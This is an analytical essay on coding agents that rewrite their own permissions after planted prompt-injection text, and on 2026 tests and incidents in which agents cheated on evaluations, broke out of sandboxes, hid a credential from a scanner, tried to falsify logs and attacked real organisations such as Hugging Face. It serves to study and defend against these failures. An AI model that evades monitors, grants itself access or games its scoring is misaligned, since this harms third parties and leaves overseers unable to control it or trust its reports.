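Copilot had to follow the planted text only once, because the setting was then saved in the project's files. If a developer had later deleted the text and started a new conversation, Copilot would still have run commands on that project without asking.

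The attacker supplied the goal and, in the planted text, specified which setting Copilot should change. The demonstration is therefore strong evidence that a hijacked agent could remove its own guardrail, but it doesn't show that an agent would come up with the idea in pursuit of some other goal.

The models resisted to some extent. GitHub's researcher found that they often ignored planted instructions at first, so an attacker had to adjust the wording. Rehberger tried hiding the instructions in invisible characters and found the attack much less reliable, partly because models often refused. Neither published a success rate, but even a low one can be enough for an attacker who plants the same text in a thousand projects and needs it to work in only one.

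### The same weakness in other agents

In July 2025 Rehberger found a similar flaw in Amp, a coding agent made by Sourcegraph, which fixed it within days. Amp kept its list of pre-approved commands in the user's private folder, outside the project, where most agents can't write. Embrace the Red's *Amp Code* describes how Amp could write there without asking, so it could add commands to its own list. The post points out that the model could have done this without an attacker, though the demonstration used planted text.

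Amazon's coding agent Kiro could also reconfigure itself. Amazon fixed the flaw by August 5, 2025, according to Embrace the Red's *AWS Kiro*, but nobody issued a CVE number for it. Rehberger's advice to Amazon included moving the list of allowed commands from the project to the user's profile. Moving the list helps only if the agent can't write to the new location, so this change would not have protected Amp, which already kept its list in the user's profile.

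In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) at the South Korean university KAIST searched systematically for such flaws in eight widely used coding agents. They got five of the agents, in their default settings, to run any command the researchers chose without the user's approval. For example, one agent kept the on/off switch for approvals in a project file that it could overwrite. The researchers withheld the agents' names, so this may be the Copilot flaw again. Another agent let the model decide whether each command needed approval, and planted text could make the model decide that a command didn't.

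Vendors responded by making agents ask before changing their own settings, but many developers run several agents on the same project. Embrace the Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* shows a hijacked Copilot editing the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The next time the developer used Claude Code, it loaded the changes and could run the attacker's commands. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings in the same way. Microsoft did not consider the problem severe enough to fix urgently. In a September 2025 note on *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that sensible agents had by then locked their own settings, but that running more than one agent brought the vulnerability back. In March 2026, Kaplan's *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* found that the technique still worked.

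A sandbox can have the same weakness if it protects the wrong files. OSV's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how the sandbox in which Claude Code ran commands left one settings file unprotected if the file did not exist when the sandbox started. Malicious code inside the sandbox could create the file and add commands that would run outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code started. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) dates the advisory to February 6, 2026 and gives a severity of 7.7. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2.

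Some similar flaws don't involve an agent changing its own permissions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes one in Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536, with a severity of 8.7. A malicious project could include harmful settings that Claude Code would act on before asking whether the user trusted the project. This is just as dangerous for the user, but the agent hasn't removed any of its own limits, so the case doesn't support the argument that a breached system would remove its own constraints.

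### What the counts can and cannot tell

Other researchers have found many more flaws in these products. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported that Marzouk found every AI coding tool he tested vulnerable and disclosed more than 30 flaws within six months, 24 of them with CVE numbers. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) reports over two dozen from a single project in August 2025. *Bad Vibes* (Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, 2026) lists 43 flaws in how 15 coding tools restrict access to files.

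Adding these figures together would count some flaws twice, because researchers sometimes found the same one, as Rehberger and Marzouk did with Copilot. Most of the totals also include other kinds of flaws, such as leaks of private data. Even the 43 flaws in *Bad Vibes* concern sensitive files in general, not just permission settings.

CVE numbers are a poor guide to how common the problem is. Only nine of those 43 flaws received one, and some of those numbers were not yet public. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman say that most big vendors fixed flaws quickly but were slow to assign numbers, and they warn that a coding agent with few CVEs probably has more than a few flaws. The count depends heavily on how many researchers look at a product and what its vendor chooses to publish.

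A single working demonstration proves that attackers can reach the guardrail in a particular version of a product. To estimate how often they do, we would need to know how many agents encountered planted text, how many obeyed it, and how many changed their permissions as a result, and none of these reports has those figures. Microsoft's "no" under exploitation reflects what the company knew on the day it published the flaw. Some successful attacks may have gone unnoticed, because an agent's edit to a settings file can look like ordinary work. The reports justify fixing the design, but a developer can't use them to estimate how likely an attack is this year.

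### Putting permissions out of reach

Vendors have mostly repaired these flaws in one of two ways. The first is to make the agent ask before it edits a sensitive file. GitHub announced this for Copilot's settings, along with a ban on edits outside the project. This is convenient for developers, who can still let the agent change a harmless setting. But the agent can still access the file, so the vendor has to list every sensitive file and check every route by which the agent could change one.

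Later reports show that such checks can easily miss something. In *RCE in VSCode Copilot Chat*, ahacker1 (2026) found that Copilot's new confirmation step did not examine every file that an edit would affect, so Copilot could still change a sensitive file without permission. Several of the flaws in *Bad Vibes* arose similarly, from checks that covered a protected file under one name but not under another. In July 2026, the security company Intezer (2026) reported another bypass of Kiro's approval step, this time through a malicious configuration file, and argued that the platform itself has to protect high-risk actions.

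The other fix is to store permissions where the agent cannot write. The operating system or a separate service then blocks the change, whatever the model outputs and whichever tool it uses. A coding agent, for example, could run in a container (a sandbox with its own files) while its permission settings stay on the computer outside the container. GitHub recommends containers as an extra layer of defence against prompt injection, and Ashkenazi and Tsukerman also advise running coding agents in them.

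A container alone may not be enough. If the harness reads its permissions from a project folder inside the container, the agent can still switch off its approval step. The damage would mostly stay inside the container, but the agent could misuse any passwords or network connections available there. The harness should therefore ignore permission settings in any file the agent can edit or create. The same restriction has to apply to every other agent on the machine.

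This slows some work. A team can no longer share permissions just by including them in a project, and an agent can't finish setting up its own tools without a person's help. The shop loses almost nothing, because it has no reason to let a customer-service agent change its own refund limit.

### What attackers did in recovered logs

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, published some of the best evidence on how attackers actually behave. It had collected prompt logs and other files from people who used coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, for hacking, fraud and similar work. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed the files online.

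Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Most users claimed to have permission, for example by saying they owned the target or were in a hacking competition, and the model often accepted this without checking. Some divided a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces. One group spread its attacks across more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the whole plan.

In one case, a model objected to a plan to send mass emails to people who had never signed up. The operator then falsely claimed that the addresses belonged to former members of his own website. The model dropped its objection and invented an innocent explanation for why the address lists had other companies' names, though the operator's own files contradicted it. This resembles the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach found in smaller models, except that here the operator's claim prompted it.

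Some models did refuse requests. One wouldn't test a company's systems without proof of authorisation. Another began to resist helping a user build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after it had written the basic version. When a third refused to look for weaknesses in an app, its user switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work. Talos gives no rates, and people who leave their logs exposed may be less careful than other attackers, so the logs can't show how often a false claim of permission succeeds.

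Two users made lasting changes. One wrote into the agent's permanent memory that all targets were "pre-approved" and that the agent should work without ethical refusals. Every later session then started with both statements. The other user had a permission file that let the agent run 121 kinds of command without stopping to ask.

In both cases a person weakened the guardrails on an agent that was already working for them. The 121 approvals were not a breach, because an approval step protects the user, who is free to turn it off. Moving permissions out of the agent's reach would not have stopped either user. The model provider would have to stop people like these with its own safeguards, such as classifiers on its servers. The logs are little help in estimating how often attackers make a victim's agent change its own settings, because most traces of that would be on the victim's computer.

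## Tests and incidents of 2026 in which agents crossed limits without being attacked

In several tests and incidents of 2026, an agent working on an assignment from people entitled to give it came up against a limit and found a way past it. No attacker had planted text, as one had in the Copilot demonstration, and nobody had loosened the agent's limits, as the people in the Cisco Talos logs had.

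### How often agents take forbidden shortcuts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a model's hacking ability by having it break into a simulated network and find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. The model may attack only certain machines, and each task has rules about how. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often models, without being prompted to cheat, broke those rules or left the permitted area to get the flag by a shortcut. Another language model read the record of each run and marked any attempt to do so.

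According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI found no clear link with capability and thinks how a company trains a model matters more, but five models from two companies are too few to settle that. With 475 runs, chance alone could move a rate by about three percentage points either way, so the differences among the OpenAI models may be due to chance.

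The true rates are probably higher, because the reviewing model can miss cases. Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal it either. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40%. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether a step would break the rules, dropped it, and took a different forbidden step instead.

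*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether telling models not to cheat reduces cheating, using 22 models and 23 hacking tasks. With no such instruction, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under it. The remaining cheating shifted from looking up answers online towards probing the test's own infrastructure, which is arguably worse.

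Those tasks all told the model to hack something, which may make a forbidden break-in seem like a small extra step. Gray Swan's test, published in December 2026, measures cheating on ordinary tasks by putting 20 models through 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

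| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and GPT-5.4's 14.1% come from very different tasks, so they don't show that OpenAI cut cheating seventeenfold. But rates also vary widely within Gray Swan's own test, where the seven lowest all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That fits AISI's view that training matters, although the models also differ in age and size.

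At a rate of 0.8%, an agent would still cheat in about eight of every 1,000 such tasks. Most cheats of this kind do little damage, but in the incidents of 2026, agents taking shortcuts went outside the test and into other people's computers.

### Four incidents side by side

Three organisations published accounts of incidents they found in their own tests or internal use. None of the agents had been jailbroken, and no outsider had planted instructions for them. The accounts differ most in the state of the enforced boundary.

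| Incident | Did anyone jailbreak the model? | Learned safeguards | Enforced boundary | What stopped the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | No | Training on; no monitor of whole runs | Flawed sandbox | Nothing until it had posted its results; OpenAI then closed the post and later paused access |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No | Training on; production system prompt, classifiers and reviewing model off | Flawed sandbox | A security alert, after which OpenAI halted the tests |
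| AISI's hacking test | No | Training on; developers' hacking classifiers off | Internet deliberately open | A security alert; a person had already refused the agent's malicious code |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | No | Training on; classifiers and usual monitoring off | Internet open through a configuration mistake | One model stopped itself; nobody noticed the others until a later review |

### Two sandboxes that gave way

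OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for a very long time. Researchers gave it a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. The model instead followed the challenge's own instructions, which said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

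The model's sandbox should have stopped it from posting its work to GitHub. Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up on posting. This one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and used it to post. The assignment had nothing to do with hacking, and the result was harmless enough that other contestants built on it. Confusion over instructions was partly responsible, but it explains only why the model chose GitHub, not why it tried to get around a blocked connection.

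In another case, the same model tried to recover other contestants' private solutions from the system that scored them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and stated openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing so to get past the scanner. It had learned what the scanner looked for by being blocked, without an attacker explaining it.

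OpenAI withdrew its staff's access to the model and built a monitor that examines a whole run instead of one action at a time. When the company replayed a small set of past failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the ones they missed were minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards in the following weeks.

The Hugging Face intrusion was far larger. It grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into software to retrieve a flag. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but many could install software packages from the same internal store, called Artifactory.

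OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have been working alone used the store to leave one another messages. They also exploited previously unknown flaws to reach the internet through it. Some then searched Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for the answers to their test. From July 11 to 13 they ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

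OpenAI had tested and validated this sandbox, but there had been warning signs. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the first message dates from May 12, and agents first reached the internet through the flaws on May 26. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July, agents overloaded Artifactory until it failed. Engineers blocked the routes they knew about, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7, but within a day agents had found another way out.

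The sandbox failed Anderson's third condition, that a monitor be small enough to analyse completely. Artifactory decided which requests left the sandbox, so it was in effect part of the boundary. But it was a general-purpose commercial product with far more functions than fetching packages required, and the agents found flaws in several of them. Such a boundary is hard by design and may hold for years against weaker attackers, but it stops being hard once the system inside can find the flaws.

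### Two tests with the internet open

In late July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times, using seven models. The agents did not have to break out, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) found that in ten of the runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations, in 19 separate ways.

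In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, which makes the large difference between the models harder to interpret. One agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

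AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent with an open internet connection has little to gain from breaking out, just as the refund agent has no reason to raise a limit that doesn't block it.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a Claude model broke into the systems of a real organisation. The six runs affected three organisations, and neither of the two that Anthropic could reach had noticed the intrusion.

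In each case the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the tests had left the connection open. The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
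- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. It had reasoned early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that the internet it could see was a fake.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it worked out that the company was real, it stopped.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't the chance that a Claude model with an accidental internet connection will attack somebody. Calculating that chance would require knowing how many of the runs had such a connection and a reason to use it.

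### Mistaken about the test, or reasoning towards an excuse

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By Anthropic's account, the models believed their prompt and carried out the exercise as instructed. If so, the incidents provide little evidence about whether learned restraint holds, because the models had no reason to think restraint was called for.

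After a fuller assessment, Anthropic changed its view and concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way, favouring whatever let them continue, and had been reckless about the harm they might do. The assessment covered about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases beyond a fourth incident, from January 2026, which staff had found in the meantime. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

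The best evidence comes from rerunning the Mythos 5 incident from various points and changing what the model saw. When researchers made it clearer that the model was on the real internet, it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but continued much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same tool results without the history of the run, were much more likely to interpret the results as coming from a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but usually didn't when doing so would have ended its task.

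The same method took some of the shine off the research model's decision to stop. In most reruns it continued the attack.

This resembles the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach found in small reasoning models, except that here the excuse was that nothing was real. Anthropic also tried its newer monitors, which are guardrails outside the model, on the old transcripts. Those that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to the same conclusion, that the environment was simulated.

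In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a more literal version of the same thing, in which models wrote jailbreak-like instructions to themselves. Once in the model's input, such an instruction could work much as a stranger's would. Premise 4 of the argument assumes that something has disabled the system's restraint, and that step may not need an attacker if the system can produce the disabling text itself. But a model can write such text without being changed by it. To show that the text weakened a guardrail, researchers would have to remove it and see whether the behaviour went away, as Yong and Bach did with the excuses they studied.

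### Agents that gave themselves new powers

The agents in these incidents mostly went around limits, which leaves the limits in place for the next agent. The argument about breached systems concerns agents that remove or rewrite limits, and OpenAI's technical report also includes some cases of this.

In the plainest example, from a training run, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site so that it showed a particular time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser ran with full administrative rights. It used those rights to rewrite the file that determines who may act as an administrator, gave itself that power, and changed the time on the post.

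Much like the hijacked Copilot, the agent edited its own permissions, but nobody told it to. It did so to finish a trivial task. The training system then rewarded it for succeeding, which makes similar behaviour more likely. The agent could reach the permission file only because somebody had given the browser more power than it needed, so an ordinary precaution would have prevented the episode.

During the Hugging Face incident, agents also made themselves administrators of Artifactory, and on July 19 they gained full control of a cluster of machines in OpenAI's research network. From there they altered the network itself by creating new connections between internal systems and the internet, whereas earlier they had used an existing gap in its boundary.

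Some agents also tried to erase or falsify their logs to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed to change the record of tool use affected the logs that its scorers and monitors actually read. The agents couldn't reach those logs, even though they had got past many other controls.

### What the missing safeguards would have done

The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran without most of the protections that OpenAI puts around its products. Afterwards the company built a test of how often agents attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, and ran it with and without some of those protections. With the harness and system prompt from the production version of ChatGPT, the attack rate could fall more than 100-fold. The technical report gives a similar figure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and calls those experiments preliminary.

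This is the strongest evidence in the episode that soft guardrails matter. By comparison, a strict prompt cut cheating only about fourfold in Kouremetis's experiment, although that concerned milder behaviour. However, OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness (the software around the model) together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the drop. "Could fall" also suggests a best case. Even a 100-fold drop could leave a problem. If agents attacked infrastructure in 5% of runs before the drop, they would still do so in one run in 2,000 after it, and a company that ran 20,000 tests would expect ten attacks.

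Some agents held back even without those protections. Several read the message board and left. One called breaking into Hugging Face "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and added, "We won't." When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another objected to sending the email through infrastructure that the agents had exploited. A few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Training had evidently given these models some restraint, and some of them kept to it while other agents carried out the break-in.

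But restraint in some agents doesn't protect anybody if others carry on, and another agent could persuade a restrained one to continue. One agent paused because it recognised that Hugging Face was outside its assignment. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. No outsider had attacked it, but the effect was the same as a prompt injection, because the agent let text from a source with no authority override the conclusion it had just reached.

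Monitors would probably have helped as well. OpenAI says that its current system for reading agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and that those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of them. Like a defence's score on a fixed set of known attacks, these results may not hold for new cases, because the companies tested their monitors on incidents they had already studied.

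OpenAI responded with both soft and hard guardrails. It added training on when to stop, and it now requires its stronger models' reasoning to be monitored during tests. It also cut the research sandboxes off from Artifactory entirely and is adding separate layers of isolation, so that a single compromised service no longer provides a way out.

### Why agents went so far

OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to reward hacking, which its training had accidentally encouraged. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could query but not see. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and got full marks. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the research model and found that this sort of probing had become more common as training went on. A model that has been rewarded for searching its surroundings for a way round the task is likely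 to try that again in a test.

Impossible tasks gave the agents more occasion to cross limits. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have no solution. The 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

The other incidents fit this pattern, though not perfectly. AISI had misconfigured some of its prompts, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that no permitted solution existed. In AISI's earlier study of cheating, a model given a task that was accidentally unsolvable ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. But some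 of AISI's agents crossed limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly, so impossible tasks can't be the only cause.

Persistence turned failed tasks into incidents. The longer OpenAI's agents were allowed to reason, the more likely they were to find and join the message board. Anthropic's incidents each took 10 to 34 hours of active work. Companies train agents to be persistent because customers want them to finish long jobs, so this cause will be hard to remove. OpenAI is instead trying to teach its models when to stop, for instance by rewarding them for reporting that a task is broken.

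The agents also persisted because of a false belief about how they were scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get it past the scorer. Some had read online that the scorer also checked how an agent had found the flag. OpenAI's version didn't check that, so much of the attack on Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

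Finally, agents copied one another. About 1,200 of them used the message board. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports later experiments on more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models, which suggest how easily this happens. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did, so catching a cheat isn't enough if other agents can still read about it. The effect carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one.

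### How far the incidents can be generalised

Three of the four incidents took place in hacking tests, where the assignment is to break into something. Customers don't normally give agents such assignments or get models with the classifiers switched off. OpenAI calls its case an "outlier scenario" that needed several unlikely things to coincide. That may be true of the intrusion as a whole, but the individual conditions were less unusual. Broken tasks, long runs and excess permissions occur in ordinary software work, and the long-running model broke through its sandbox on a task unrelated to hacking.

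The number of independent events is also small. The 1,200 agents on the message board were reading one another's posts, so their behavior is closer to one large event than to 1,200 separate ones. Anthropic's incidents all came from tests by the same outside firm. Nobody can calculate from these events how often an agent in normal use will cross a limit.

Newer models may do better. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in an actual simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do on the real internet.

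Almost everything known about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible for them. The main outside check so far is a study of the Hugging Face case by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) of the research groups METR and Redwood Research, who worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, which leaves out the warnings in May and June.

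Some incidents may well have gone unreported. In September, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on an abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode, and said it would publish rules for reporting such behaviour.
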